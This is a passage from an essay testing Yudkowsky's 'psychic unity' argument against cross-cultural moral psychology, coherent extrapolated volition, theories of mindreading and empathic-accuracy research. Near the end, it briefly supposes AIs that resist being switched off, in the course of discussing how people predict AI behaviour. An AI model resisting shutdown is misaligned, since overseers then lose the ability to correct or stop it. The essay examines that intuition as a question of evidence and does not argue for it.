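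These results are weaker evidence for universality than they look. Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues (2024), in *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity*, point out that 39% of the participants were in the United States and that the researchers recruited through universities and an online labour market. More than 700 million adults have never been to school, and studies of this kind rarely reach them. Some samples also represented their countries poorly. In the United Arab Emirates, up to 61% of participants were migrants. The average sample was culturally closer to the United States than Germany is, according to an index based on surveys of values.

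Schimmelpfennig and colleagues then simulated the project to see what it could have detected. They assumed a typical effect of 0.35 standard deviations among Americans that shrank with cultural distance and vanished in the most distant countries. Even then, the comparison of WEIRD and less WEIRD samples would have found a significant difference only 28% of the time. If the effect only halved in those countries, the figure was 4%. The three scientists who wrote the WEIRD paper also helped write this criticism, so they are defending their own thesis, but the calculation is easy to follow and the small range of samples is documented. When the team reanalysed the data with a better measure of culture, the conclusions hardly changed, as one would expect if the samples were too alike.

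The simulation is less of a problem for very large effects, because they are easier to compare. The bias about essays is one of these effects. It is safe to say that students in many countries share it, but it is not known whether Shiwiar hunters do.

### The grain of what people share

How similar people's minds seem depends on how much detail one describes them in. Some visual processing, including the processing that produces the Müller-Lyer illusion, seems to be the same in everyone and is probably much older than humankind. People everywhere feel fear, anger and grief, recognise faces, and notice when somebody has broken a rule. No study described here has found a society whose members lack any of these broad capacities. The evidence is mixed when they are described in more detail. People differ in how they interpret a gasping face, how they group objects, and apparently how they see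 some figures.

Predicting people's behavior by empathy often requires details that vary between cultures. A foreigner at a funeral can correctly assume that the widow is grieving, and can guess from experience what grief makes people want, but may have no idea whether she will wail, sit in silence or tell jokes about her husband, and may misread her face when she does. Yudkowsky's second step, that all humans run the same mental machinery, is well supported if it means that people have the same kinds of emotions and abilities. The cross-cultural evidence does not support the stronger claim that every part of the mind works the same way in all adults.

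## Is moral judgement the same everywhere?

A person needs to know what a neighbour cares about to predict the neighbour's revenge, but doesn't have to care about the same things. One AI can act for both of them only if they want things that they can both have. Yudkowsky also used psychic unity as a reason to hope that human values overlap enough to guide a very powerful AI.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

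In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky proposed that a future superintelligent AI should have the goal of working out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. He did not want its programmers to write down their own moral principles instead, because people have hundreds of drives and any short list would leave most of them out. The programmers might also be as wrong about something as slaveholders were about slavery.

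Yudkowsky's simplest example is a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in Yudkowsky's terms Fred's "volition" is to have box B. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others, but Fred's real motive is hatred, and he hopes one day to be someone who hates nobody. An AI that could see all this would not count the killing as something Fred wants.

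The AI would act only where many people's extrapolated wishes agree, which is what "coherent" means here. In Yudkowsky's first version of the rules, a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity could offset a weak, confused one held by 60%, and preventing something took less agreement than bringing it about. He already doubted these rules when he published them.

Yudkowsky argued that people's wishes might cohere, partly because some disagreements come from factual mistakes, poor reasoning, or impulses that people would rather not have. He also thought hatreds tend to cancel out, since Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other want opposite things, while the wishes of people like Gandhi and Martin Luther King add up.

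None of these reasons mentions genes, but the first two work only if people are fundamentally alike. Suppose two people quarrel about a dam, and one doesn't know it will flood a village. Telling that person ends the quarrel only if both care about the villagers. Yudkowsky also guessed that most people wish to be better than they are, because the wish "looks culturally universal", though he called this reasoning worthless. He accepted that humanity might want nothing coherent, in which case the AI should shut down safely. His plan could therefore be tried without psychic unity, but the AI would probably find no coherent wishes to carry out.

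### Disagreement as error

In *The Meaning of Right* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that when people call something right, they are applying a huge mental computation. It checks whether anyone died, whether people are happy and in control of their lives, whether justice was done, and much else. It also includes every argument that would change the speaker's mind. Nobody can inspect all of it, so people can be wrong about what their own morality implies.

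*Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, a post from the following month, applies this to Bob, who says abortion is wrong, and Sally, who says it isn't. Bob may be mistaken about what a fetus can sense, or his religious upbringing may still influence him even though he no longer accepts it as a reason. But he and Sally contradict each other only if "wrong" stands for nearly the same computation in both of them. Otherwise they are like an AI built to make paperclips and an AI built to make pencils, which do different things without either being in error. Yudkowsky thought this was an extreme thing to say about a fellow human. In *The Meaning of Right*, he called psychic unity the "obvious reason for hope" that human moral disagreements can be resolved.

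This makes ordinary disagreement hard to use as evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) quotes the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus, who concluded that nothing is good or bad by nature because some people think a thing good and others think the same thing bad. Yudkowsky could answer that the disagreements Sextus had in mind came from mistakes. But then agreement is no better as evidence. Two people may both support a ban on some drug, one to protect addicts and the other to punish them, and find out only later how little they have in common. Yudkowsky accepted that more knowledge could end agreements as well as create them.

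He suggested an informal test, reading a morality tale from a distant culture to see whether you can tell what view it is meant to support. Most people probably can. But as one commenter pointed out, people can also work out what natural selection favours without wanting it themselves.

### Tim Tyler's objection

Tim Tyler, who had also challenged the genetic argument in the comments on *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, objected that similar minds can have conflicting goals. If everyone wants to promote their own interests, the desires all humans share may be few and not very interesting. Kant made a similar point in 1788 with a remark attributed to Francis I of France, that he and his brother Charles wanted the same thing, which was Milan.

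People can share a psychological mechanism and still have different goals, so more psychic unity does not ensure agreement. For example, if the same mechanism makes every parent favour their own children, each parent wants different children to do well.

Selfish people can still agree about some things. If five heirs each want the whole of a house, the other four will oppose each heir's wish, but all five may prefer equal shares to a fight that four of them would lose. Tyler's objection therefore reduces what an AI could do on everyone's behalf but doesn't eliminate it.

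Yudkowsky had already described a worse possibility, in which selfish people agree too easily. If 80% of people cared only about themselves, even after extrapolation, they might support a rule letting computer owners do whatever they like with their machines, including creating conscious beings and torturing them, because they would lose nothing by it. Yudkowsky called this "a real possibility" and refused to exclude it in advance, because the programmers would then be imposing their own morality on everyone else. His safeguard was that the programmers could refuse to switch the system on, or appoint a "Last Judge" who could examine the outcome and veto it. Proof that all humans have the same moral psychology would not remove this danger, since that psychology might be selfish.

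### Accidents and intentions

Many psychologists have assumed that people everywhere judge an act partly by what the person meant to do. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues tested this with 322 people in ten societies (*Small-scale Societies Exhibit Fundamental Variation in the Role of Intentions*, 2016). Eight were small-scale societies of foragers, herders or gardeners, and two were Western, one urban and one rural. Participants judged characters in short stories. In one, a man took another man's bag from a market, either on purpose or because it looked like his own. In another, a man put insecticide into a water supply, either knowing it was poison or believing it was safe.

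People in Los Angeles excused honest mistakes almost completely, unlike people in most of the other societies. In some places, participants judged a man who poisoned water by mistake to be nearly or exactly as bad as one who did it deliberately. Barrett and colleagues suggested that the pattern familiar from industrialised societies may be a fairly recent cultural norm rather than a built-in feature of moral judgement.

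Five years later, in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* (2021), Clark Barrett and the neuroscientist Rebecca Saxe argued against reading these results as evidence that some cultures simply pay less attention to minds. They pointed out that every society in the study accepted some reasons for hitting a man, such as self-defence or the need to get past him to put out a fire. The societies differed modestly in how much weight they gave to intentions overall, and about twice as much in how bad they thought particular offences were.

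Ethnographic records show a similar mixture. In a database of 146 societies, researchers found usable information for 38 on whether people were punished regardless of intention. Sixteen of these had a rule of this kind, usually for killings. Of 71 societies with information about collective guilt, 45 held whole families or groups responsible for what one member did. But a society that ignores intention in killings may still consider it for other wrongs. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* (Astuti and Bloch, 2015) describes communities in Madagascar that expect incest to bring disaster on everyone, even when the couple did not know they were related. If someone breaks a neighbour's bucket, the same people ask whether it was an accident. Western courts also impose liability without fault in certain cases.

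The anthropologist Dan Sperber pointed out in *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, a reply to the 2016 study, that taking intentions into account can be universal and still vary in form across cultures. That fits Tooby and Cosmides's distinction between innate and manifest psychology. But it is less comforting for a project that needs people to agree on verdicts, because a man who poisons a well by mistake could still be judged more harshly in one village than in another.

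An experiment in Fiji suggests how reflection might affect such differences. Indigenous Fijians on Yasawa Island judged accidental harm more harshly than Indo-Fijians and North Americans did. Prompting people to focus on the characters' thoughts influenced the Yasawa islanders more than the other groups. The islanders could evidently use information about thoughts but did not normally give it much attention. This doesn't show that more reflection would lead them to judge as North Americans do, and North Americans might also change their minds if they thought longer about the people harmed.

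### Dividing money

Studies using stories measure what people say, so the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran games for real money in fifteen small-scale societies and published the full results in 2005. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, often worth at least a day's wages, with an anonymous partner. If the partner refuses, neither gets anything. A purely selfish partner would accept any amount, so a selfish proposer would offer almost nothing.

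People did not play this way in any of the fifteen societies, but their average offers varied widely, from about a quarter of the money among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to well over half among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. University students in industrialised countries usually offer 40% to 50% and often refuse less than 20%, whereas the Machiguenga almost never refused a low offer. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some people refused offers of more than half.

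The Au and Gnau may have been following a local rule, since accepting a large gift among them creates an obligation. Lamalera's whale hunters depend on large crews and divide each catch by elaborate rules. Across the fifteen societies, people tended to offer more where they traded more in markets and where they gained more from cooperating in daily life. Age, sex and wealth did not consistently predict how individuals played.

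Baumard and Sperber's criticism that people in different places may interpret the same game as different situations applies strongly to these results. When the experimenters explained another game to the Orma of Kenya, in which players contribute to a common pot, people recognised it as *harambee*, the local custom of collecting money for projects such as a school, and gave generously. The differences may therefore come from how people interpret the game and not from how much they value fairness. Yudkowsky would count differences in interpretation as resolvable by "knowing more". But there is no correct answer to whether an anonymous game is really a gift or a school collection, so more knowledge would not necessarily make everyone play alike.

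### The Moral Machine

Edmond Awad and colleagues collected a much larger set of judgements with the *Moral Machine*, a website about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. Visitors chose which of two groups the car should kill. The groups differed in features such as size, age, sex and whether they were crossing legally. In 2018 the team reported about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

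The strongest preferences worldwide were for saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Countries fell into three broad clusters that differed in how strong these preferences were. The preference for the young was much weaker in a mostly Asian and Middle Eastern cluster, and the preference for humans over pets was weaker in a cluster that included much of Latin America.

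The participants were self-selected internet users, disproportionately young men, so the study missed most of the people whom critics of WEIRD samples want psychologists to include. The site also made participants choose between two groups. When the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray let people say that the car should treat both groups equally, most did so for features such as age and sex. Some of the preferences the Moral Machine recorded may therefore reflect the lack of that option.

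In a second study by Awad and colleagues, published in 2020, about 70,000 people in 42 countries judged three versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. In every country, people were most willing to divert the trolley onto a track where it would kill one person, and least willing to push someone in front of it. But how acceptable people found each act varied a good deal between countries. *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports high acceptance of the sacrifice among gardeners in Nicaragua, so people outside industrial societies may be willing to make it too.

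### Seven kinds of cooperation

The best-known evidence for moral universals comes from Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse. Their theory treats morality as a collection of solutions to the problems of living together, and predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly, and respecting others' property.

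In 2019 they published a test based on ethnographic accounts of 60 societies. They found 962 passages that showed whether people thought one of the seven behaviours was good or bad. In 961 of them, people thought it was good. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where an ethnographer reported that stealing openly could be admirable because it showed that the thief was not afraid of anyone. Even this case could be read as people valuing bravery above respect for property. The researchers found most of the seven values in most of the societies, and equally often in every region.

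Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry extended the work in 2024. They listed words associated with each of the seven values and had a computer count them in descriptions of 196 more societies, bringing the total to 256. Most values again appeared in most societies, with minor differences between regions and ways of making a living. Counting words is a rougher method than reading, because it shows that ethnographers mentioned courage when describing a people's morals but is less informative about what those people thought of it. The team checked the method against the earlier hand coding and found that the two agreed reasonably well.

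Both studies looked for values that the theory had already named and, like Brown's list of universals, they depend on what ethnographers chose to write down. Still, these weaknesses don't easily explain a result of 961 out of 962. If moralities could vary without limit, ethnographers should have found more peoples who despise courage or think it shameful to feed one's parents.

### Weights and boundaries

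Curry and his colleagues recorded whether people approve of a behaviour, other things being equal, while the games and dilemmas mostly show what people do when one good thing competes with another. People can share the same values but weigh them differently. For example, two officials in different countries may both believe in family loyalty and fairness, yet one gives a job to a nephew and the other gives it to a better-qualified stranger.

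Societies also differ over whom their values protect. Helping one's group is a universal value, but it doesn't specify who belongs to the group, and two tribes that both admire courage in battle may each admire it in the men who raid the other. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* found that, overall, people in five small-scale and two large-scale societies condemned a wrong less if it had happened long ago or far away, or if a local authority approved of it. This tendency may itself be universal, but it inclines people in different places to care about different victims.

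How much these differences matter to someone else depends on their kind. Imagine that an AI must divide resources between a person's kin and strangers. The person puts a weight w on kin and 1 − w on strangers, and each extra unit does less good than the one before. If a share x goes to kin, let the person's satisfaction be

w ln x + (1 − w) ln(1 − x).

This is highest when x = w, so someone with w = 0.6 wants a 60:40 split. If the AI follows a person with w = 0.4 instead, the result for the first person is only as bad as getting their preferred split of 8% fewer resources. But if the AI follows someone who gives strangers no weight, strangers get nothing, and the loss in this formula is unlimited for anybody who cares about them.

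The formula is only an illustration, and it assumes diminishing returns. If returns didn't diminish, each person would want everything spent on whichever group they weighted more heavily, and small differences in weight would matter a great deal. When returns do diminish, people who value the same things but weight them differently can live fairly well in a world arranged according to each other's weights, but disagreements about who counts are more dangerous.

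### What convergence would require

Shared moral themes are not enough to make people's values converge on reflection. The way people revise their values must also lead them from different starting points to the same place, and psychic unity does not guarantee this. All children are born able to learn a language, but a Norwegian speaker cannot come to speak Quechua just by thinking. If morality works in the same way, with shared machinery but weights and boundaries supplied by each society, reflection might only make people's different moralities more consistent.

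Some changes of mind look like the correction of errors. Defenders of slavery told themselves falsehoods about the people they enslaved, and many of their arguments depended on those falsehoods. Other disagreements may go deeper. In the 1940s the philosopher Richard Brandt lived among the Hopi of Arizona and noticed that children tied up small birds and played with them so roughly that the birds seldom lived long. The adults did not seem to mind much. Brandt looked for a factual belief that would explain this, such as that birds feel no pain or are rewarded after death, and could not find one. He concluded that he and the Hopi probably had a basic difference of attitude. One visitor's enquiries cannot show that argument would never have changed their minds (or Brandt's), but Yudkowsky's hope has to hold in cases like this.

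Choosing a direction for reflection is also difficult. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg ranked moral reasoning in stages, with abstract principles at the top. People from individualistic societies appeal to such principles more often, and people from collectivist societies to convention. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* rejects the explanation that the second group's development has been held back, and raises the possibility that the ranking itself is Western. If an AI extrapolated everybody towards Kohlberg's top stage, they would agree only because the AI had assumed the same endpoint for all of them. Yudkowsky avoided this by letting each person's own ideals set the direction. But two people may then move further apart, for example if one wishes to be more obedient to their parents and the other wishes to be more independent of theirs.

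Even if strong universality were true, it would therefore not be enough for coherent extrapolated volition. The plan also requires people's ways of changing their minds to converge, and nobody has tested that across cultures over anything like the years of learning and argument Yudkowsky had in mind. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has raised the related question of whether humans are aligned even with each other. The evidence makes some agreement likely, particularly about what to prevent. For example, almost everyone would want an AI to stop a plague that threatened their own children. But the evidence gives much less reason to expect agreement about how much to sacrifice for strangers, or about what people owe to a bird on a string.

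## Do people read other minds by simulation or by theory?

Yudkowsky's argument assumes that people predict each other by consulting their own minds. Philosophers and psychologists have disputed this since the 1980s. They have two main explanations of "mindreading", the ability to work out what others think, want and feel. According to simulation theory, people do this mainly by running their own mental processes on the other person's situation. According to theory-theory, they do it mainly by applying a body of knowledge about how minds work.

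*Folk Psychology* (Stich and Nichols, 1992) explains the dispute by comparing mind reading to predicting how a new aeroplane will fly. An engineer can calculate the answer from aerodynamics or test a model in a wind tunnel. Theory-theorists think people do something like the calculation when they read other minds, while simulation theorists think people use their own minds as the model.

### How a simulation runs

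The philosopher Robert Gordon proposed the modern version of simulation theory in 1986. Jane Heal argued for a similar view that same year in *Replication and Functionalism*, which she reprinted in 2003. Alvin Goldman gave the theory its fullest statement in his 2006 book *Simulating Minds*.

Suppose Maria wants to predict what her neighbour Paul will do if he thinks there is a burglar in his basement. She begins by pretending to believe that there is a burglar downstairs and to want what Paul wants, such as keeping his children safe. She also has to set aside anything she knows that Paul doesn't, for example that the noise is only her cat. Her own decision-making system then works on these pretend beliefs and desires much as it would on real ones. It runs "offline", disconnected from the systems that control her body, so she doesn't reach for the phone. It produces a pretend decision to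 call the police, and she predicts that Paul will decide to do the same.

Goldman divides this into three stages. Maria's mind produces the pretend decision, she recognises by introspection what kind of mental state it is, and she attributes that state to Paul. Gordon thinks she can skip the introspection. He also thinks she can imagine being Paul, as an actor becomes a character, and not just imagine herself in Paul's house. The difference matters if Maria and Paul are unlike. If Maria is timid and Paul is not, then by imagining herself in his house she learns only what a timid person would do there.

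Stich and Nichols name two conditions for Maria to simulate Paul successfully. Her decision-making system must resemble his, and her pretend beliefs and desires must be close to his real ones. Psychic unity helps with the first condition, but she needs information about Paul to meet the second.

People's own mental states can distort their simulations of others at several points. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997), simulation theorists hold that people start by attributing their own current states to others and adjust only when they notice a relevant difference. Adjusting takes effort, and people often do too little of it, so they tend to assume that others know what they know. Moods can also interfere. Stich and Nichols (1997), in *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, describe someone who is livid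 because she thinks a person has deliberately erased her computer files. If she simulates a calm colleague in this state, she may predict the decision an angry person would make.

Daniel Dennett objected in 1987 that simulation covertly relies on theory. If he pretends to be a suspension bridge and wonders what he will do when the wind blows, his answer depends on what he knows about physics. Heal and Goldman replied that people need a theory to imitate a bridge, but not to imitate something that works as they do. Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, illustrates this with a heart. If people could disconnect their own hearts and subject them to simulated exertion, they could find out how fast someone else's heart beats after three flights of stairs without knowing any cardiology, as long as the two hearts were alike.

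The philosopher Frank Jackson answered that a simulator must at least assume that people are alike, and that this assumption is itself theory. One reply is that people have to be alike for simulation to work, but nobody has to know that they are.

This reply may save simulation theory, but it is worrying for anyone who simulates an AI. If people can simulate another mind without checking that it resembles their own, they will get an answer about an AI as readily as about a neighbour, and nothing in the procedure will show them that the AI's mind is unlike theirs. Yudkowsky wrote in 2001 that human instincts about minds have no "built-in delimiters", and simulation theory would explain why.

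### Theory-theory and children's mistakes

On the theory-theory view, Maria knows, perhaps without being able to put it into words, that people who want something and believe a certain action will get it usually take that action. She applies this rule to what she knows about Paul and doesn't have to imagine anything.

In 1992 the psychologists Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman argued that children build their knowledge of other minds the way scientists do, by forming hypotheses and revising them when evidence contradicts them. Other theory-theorists, such as Alan Leslie, think much of this knowledge is innate and appears as the child matures.

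Much of the evidence comes from false-belief tasks, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. In one version, a doll called Sally puts her ball in a basket and leaves. Another doll, Anne, then moves the ball to a box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for the ball. Four-year-olds usually say the basket, while three-year-olds usually say the box.

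Gopnik and Wellman explain this result by saying that younger children's theory of the mind does not yet include beliefs that can be false. Simulation theorists can explain it too, since a three-year-old may be trying to see things from Sally's position but failing to set aside what he knows about the ball. The task therefore can't show which theory is right.

A less famous experiment by Wimmer and colleagues is more informative. A child and another person looked into a container together and agreed that it held only chocolate nuts. The experimenter then moved one nut into an opaque bag, out of sight of one of them, and told that person about the move. Four-year-olds who hadn't seen the move worked out what was in the bag, but when the other person hadn't seen it, most four-year-olds said that person didn't know what was in the bag.

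Stich and Nichols argue that this is hard to explain by simulation. The children had all the information they needed and would have reached the right answer by using their own reasoning as a model. Their mistake was also the opposite of egocentric, since they credited the other person with less knowledge than they would have had themselves. The result makes sense if four-year-olds have learned that people find things out by seeing them, but not yet that people also do so by inference.

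Experiments with infants complicate this account. In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that 15-month-olds looked longer when an actor who had not seen a toy move reached for it in its new hiding place. This suggested that they expected her to act on a false belief, more than two years before children pass the spoken test. Researchers have since had trouble repeating several experiments of this kind. Goldman and a colleague offered a simulationist explanation, in which infants picture the world from the actor's position without yet judging what she believes.

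### Surprising reactions

Stich and Nichols's best-known argument concerns quirks of the human mind that most people have never noticed. A model aeroplane will wobble at a certain speed if the real one does, even if the engineer doesn't know why. In the same way, people who use their own minds as models should correctly predict reactions they have no theory about.

People often fail to predict how they or others will behave. In one experiment, shoppers compared garments without knowing they were identical, and strongly preferred the ones on the right. Few people would predict this of themselves. In another, people bought one-dollar lottery tickets and could later sell them back. Those who had been handed a ticket asked for $1.96 on average, while those who had chosen their own asked for $8.67. Stich described this experiment to large classes of students, and almost none of them predicted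 the difference.

George Loewenstein and Daniel Adler's mug experiment is the cleanest test, because it compared people's predictions with their own later behaviour. Participants examined a mug, imagined owning it, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. They then received an identical mug and a real offer to buy it back. On average, they wanted more for it than they had predicted. The conditions were highly favourable to simulation, since participants were predicting their own behaviour in a simple situation a few minutes ahead.

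Heal pointed out that a belief or mood can also contaminate a simulation, so a mistaken prediction does not prove that people weren't simulating. Stich and Nichols conceded this in 1997. But neither side could suggest a contaminating belief that would make people undervalue a mug, and Heal agreed that contamination probably wasn't the explanation.

### The argument from error

In *Against simulation*, the neuroscientist Rebecca Saxe (2005) used such mistakes to make a general case against simulation. She begins with a rubber ring that shoots off the end of a spiral water slide. Many people expect the ring to keep curving through the air, but seen from above, it flies straight. Someone who predicted the ring's path with a scale model might make careless errors, but these would fall on both sides of the right answer. People's errors nearly all go in one direction, which suggests that they have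 a mistaken theory of motion. Saxe argues that people's errors about minds are lopsided in the same way.

In an experiment by Ted Ruffman, a child and an adult sat in front of a dish of red and green beads. The experimenter moved a green bead into a bag, hidden from view. The child knew the bead's colour, but the adult did not. When asked what colour the adult thought it was, the children overwhelmingly said red. Children who simulated the adult successfully would have said that she didn't know, while those who mistakenly attributed their own knowledge to her would have said green. Saxe concludes that the children were using a false rule, that people who don't know something get it wrong.

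Adults also make systematic errors. In a study by Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich, husbands and wives claimed about as much responsibility for the bad events in their marriage as for the good ones. But each predicted that the other would claim more responsibility for the good events and less for the bad, apparently because people believe that others are self-serving. In other situations people are too charitable. Saxe thinks Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which ordinary people gave a stranger what they took to be painful electric shocks, became famous because hardly anyone expects people to behave like that.

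Goldman attributes many errors to people's failure to set aside their own beliefs and wishes. He counts these egocentric errors as evidence for simulation, since a person applying a theory would have less reason to make them. Saxe accepts this explanation for cases where people assume that others know what they know. She denies that it covers the bead experiment or the married couples, because it doesn't explain why the inputs to the simulation were wrong in that particular way. Simulation theorists can say that people's beliefs about minds shape the inputs, which would account for all the errors but would also make a theory of mind part of the process.

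Saxe's argument therefore counts heavily against the view that people only simulate, but much less against the view that they simulate with some help from theory. Nichols and Stich partly retreated in 2003. They noticed that people are good at predicting one another's inferences but bad at predicting one another's biased decisions, and proposed presuming that people simulate when their predictions are accurate and use some other method when they are not. Saxe disagrees, because a rough theory can also give the right answer most of the time. She seems right that accuracy alone can't show which method people use.

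### Heal's restriction to rational thought

Heal would limit simulation to cases where one thought leads to another for a reason. For example, the obvious way to work out what an economist who expects higher inflation will conclude about interest rates is to think about inflation and interest rates. Heal allows that people know some generalities about minds, such as that beliefs and desires lead to action. But she doubts that anyone has a theory of what follows from each of the countless particular things a person might believe, so people have to think the matter through to find out.

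Simulation does not help predict mental states that are merely caused, without a reason behind them. Nobody can discover what a drug will do to a friend's mood by imagining having taken it. Heal places the mug and lottery ticket cases in this category too. Owning a mug does not make it better, so the owner's stronger attachment has no reason behind it that someone else could follow by imagining owning the mug.

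Stich and Nichols object that Heal stretches the word "rational" to fit the results. They cite a story that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave to volunteers, in which two men arrive at an airport half an hour late for different flights. One man's plane left on time, but the other's was delayed and left only five minutes before he arrived. 96% of the volunteers said the second man would be more upset, and they are probably right. But both men missed their flights through no fault of their own, so being more upset by a near miss seems no more rational than valuing a mug more because one owns it.

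Stich and Nichols would keep the idea that people can run only some of their mental processes on pretend inputs, and would use experiments to find out which. This is a sensible amendment, though it makes the theory less useful until those experiments are done. Heal's version has the advantage of explaining why thinking carefully about a subject is often the best guide to what other careful people will think about it.

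### Mirror neurons

In the early 1990s, neuroscientists in Parma who were recording from single brain cells in macaques found that some cells fired both when a monkey grasped an object and when it watched a person do so. Vittorio Gallese, a member of the team, and Goldman proposed in 1998 that these "mirror neurons" might be a basis for simulation in the brain. Researchers have since found human brain areas that respond similarly to one's own and other people's actions, pain and disgust.

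The best support for simulation comes from research on emotions. In one brain-scanning study, the same area became active when people smelled something foul and when they saw a disgusted face. People with Huntington's disease, which damages this area among others, often have trouble both feeling disgust and recognising it on a face. But they can still tell from other visual clues that somebody is disgusted, so people must have another way of recognising disgust.

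Simulation has much less support as an account of how people understand beliefs and intentions. Brain activity that accompanies understanding an action may be a result of that understanding and not its cause. Saxe proposed a test in which a person reaches for an apple that the monkey knows is no longer on the table. The person's false belief gives them a reason to reach, but there is nothing to grasp. She also pointed out that the human brain areas most active when people think about beliefs are not the mirror areas. *The neural evidence for simulation is weaker than I think you think it is* (Saxe, 2009) adds the example of a man who drives to a closed gym because he has forgotten that it is a holiday. Forgetting has no feeling for an observer's brain to mirror. Saxe accepted that observers often come to share another person's state, but found no evidence that they use the shared state to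 work out what that person is thinking.

In a 2022 review, the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Caroline Catmur concluded that mirror areas help people distinguish observed movements, such as one type of grip from another, but do not help them infer intentions. Mirror neurons therefore offer some support for simulation of simple emotions and movements, but very little for simulation as a way to predict what another mind will decide, which is the kind of prediction that matters most in the argument about AI.

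### Hybrid accounts

Most specialists now think that people both simulate and theorise. They disagree about which matters more, and the evidence does not settle the question. Nichols and Stich give the larger role to theory, while Goldman and Heal give it to simulation.

A single prediction may use both methods. Stich and Nichols suggest that people might simulate what someone will infer from a piece of news, then use a theory to predict what that person will do. They also show how a prediction based on theory can draw on the predictor's own beliefs. If Nichols had been asked in the 1990s whom Stich would expect to become president if Bill Clinton died, he would have said Al Gore. The two had never discussed it, so Nichols would have assumed that Stich shared his belief.

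Stich and Nichols concluded that "simulation" covers too many different processes to say which side has won. For the argument about AI, this means that a person can rely on another mind being like their own without consciously putting themselves in its place.

### What each account implies for AI

If simulation is basic, Yudkowsky was right about how people predict each other, and their predictions of an AI will fail wherever its machinery works differently from their own. More information about the AI's circumstances will not fix this. Someone who learns that an AI is about to be shut down can imagine being in its place and feel fear. More details may make that fear more vivid, but they will not make it more likely to match anything in the AI.

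However, the machinery only has to work alike; it doesn't have to be made of the same material. If training on human writing gave an AI processes that turn beliefs and desires into decisions much as human ones do, people could simulate it to that extent. An engineer can also use a better model than a human mind, by putting a copy of the AI in the situation and watching what it does. This resembles a wind tunnel test more closely than imagining oneself as the AI does.

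If theory is the basic way people read minds, they predict others well because they have learned or inherited a fairly accurate theory of human beings, not because they resemble the people they predict. A visitor from another planet could learn the same theory and use it just as well. Psychic unity would still explain why one theory fits everybody, but Yudkowsky would be wrong in the fourth step of his argument, which holds that the method works because the predictor resembles the other person.

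If people read minds by theory, they would mispredict an AI because their theory describes humans, and they could correct it by learning how AIs behave. The students in Barrett and Keil's study seem to have done something like this when they had descriptions of Mog, Beebo and Swek to consult. People's intuition that an AI will resist being switched off, which is weak evidence when it comes from experience of humans, could also become better evidence if they had watched many AIs, some of which resisted and some of which didn't.

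How easily people can learn to predict language models depends on which version of theory-theory is true. If Gopnik and Wellman are right, people can revise even basic assumptions about minds, although children take years to do so, even with examples all around them. If the core of the theory is innate, people may keep using it even when they know it doesn't fit language models. Developers also keep replacing their models, so a theory that fits one may not fit the next. Experiments are needed to find out whether people do learn to predict them.

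On Heal's account, a person can often predict the conclusions of an AI that reasons well by thinking about the same subject. Stich and Nichols mention that one of them could predict the other's answer to a sum by doing the sum himself, and the same method works for a pocket calculator, which has no human machinery. Heal's account would explain why Yudkowsky and Soares can take an AI's perspective to predict its means but not its goals. The goal is an input to the reasoning, so a person has to find it out in some other way.

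There is also a limit to how well people can predict an AI by thinking about the problem it is solving. Anyone who could foresee each of Deep Blue's moves by thinking about the chess could have played as well as Deep Blue. Kasparov could not foresee each move, though he could safely predict that Deep Blue would try to win.

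## How well does empathic prediction work between humans?

Yudkowsky wrote in 2006 that querying one's own brain "works fine, as an adaptive instinct" for predicting other humans, but he gave no figures. An instinct can be adaptive without being very accurate, because natural selection favours whatever beats the available alternatives. Someone who reads a rival's mood only slightly better than chance may still benefit. Psychologists have since measured how well people read one another, and the scores are lower than most people would guess.

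### Ickes's hidden camera

The American psychologist William Ickes devised the standard test of "empathic accuracy", the ability to infer the specific content of another person's thoughts and feelings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Empathy* points out that he defines it purely by results, regardless of whether people infer by simulation or by theory.

In the original version, two people chat in a waiting room while a hidden camera films them. Each then watches the recording alone and, as the psychologist Judith Hall describes it, makes two sets of judgements. They first stop the tape wherever they remember having a thought or feeling, and write it down. They then watch again, and at each point where the other person reported something, they guess what it was. Independent raters give each guess 0 points for no match, 1 for a partial match and 2 for a close one. The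 score is

accuracy = points / (2 × number of thoughts).

According to Ickes, strangers average about 20%, and close friends and married couples about 35%. Hardly anyone scores above 60%. If someone reported 30 thoughts, a typical stranger would score 12 out of 60 possible points and a typical close friend 21.

The test is hard because it scores guesses about specific thoughts. A woman who can tell that a man is bored gets little credit if he was thinking about his parking meter. Still, friends earn only about a third of the available points, so empathic prediction works "fine" only by a modest standard.

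Ickes's team compared male friends with male strangers and found that the friends scored higher mainly because they knew more about each other's lives. If a man thinks about his sister's divorce during a conversation, for example, only someone who has heard about the divorce is likely to guess it. Yudkowsky's argument would suggest that friends do better because they are more alike. The friends were more similar in sociability, and they also talked more, but neither fact explained their higher scores.

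Similarity in age doesn't seem to help much either. *Nice to meet you* (Blanke, 2015) compared how accurately adults of different ages read strangers, and the results did not depend on the stranger's age.

### Starting from oneself

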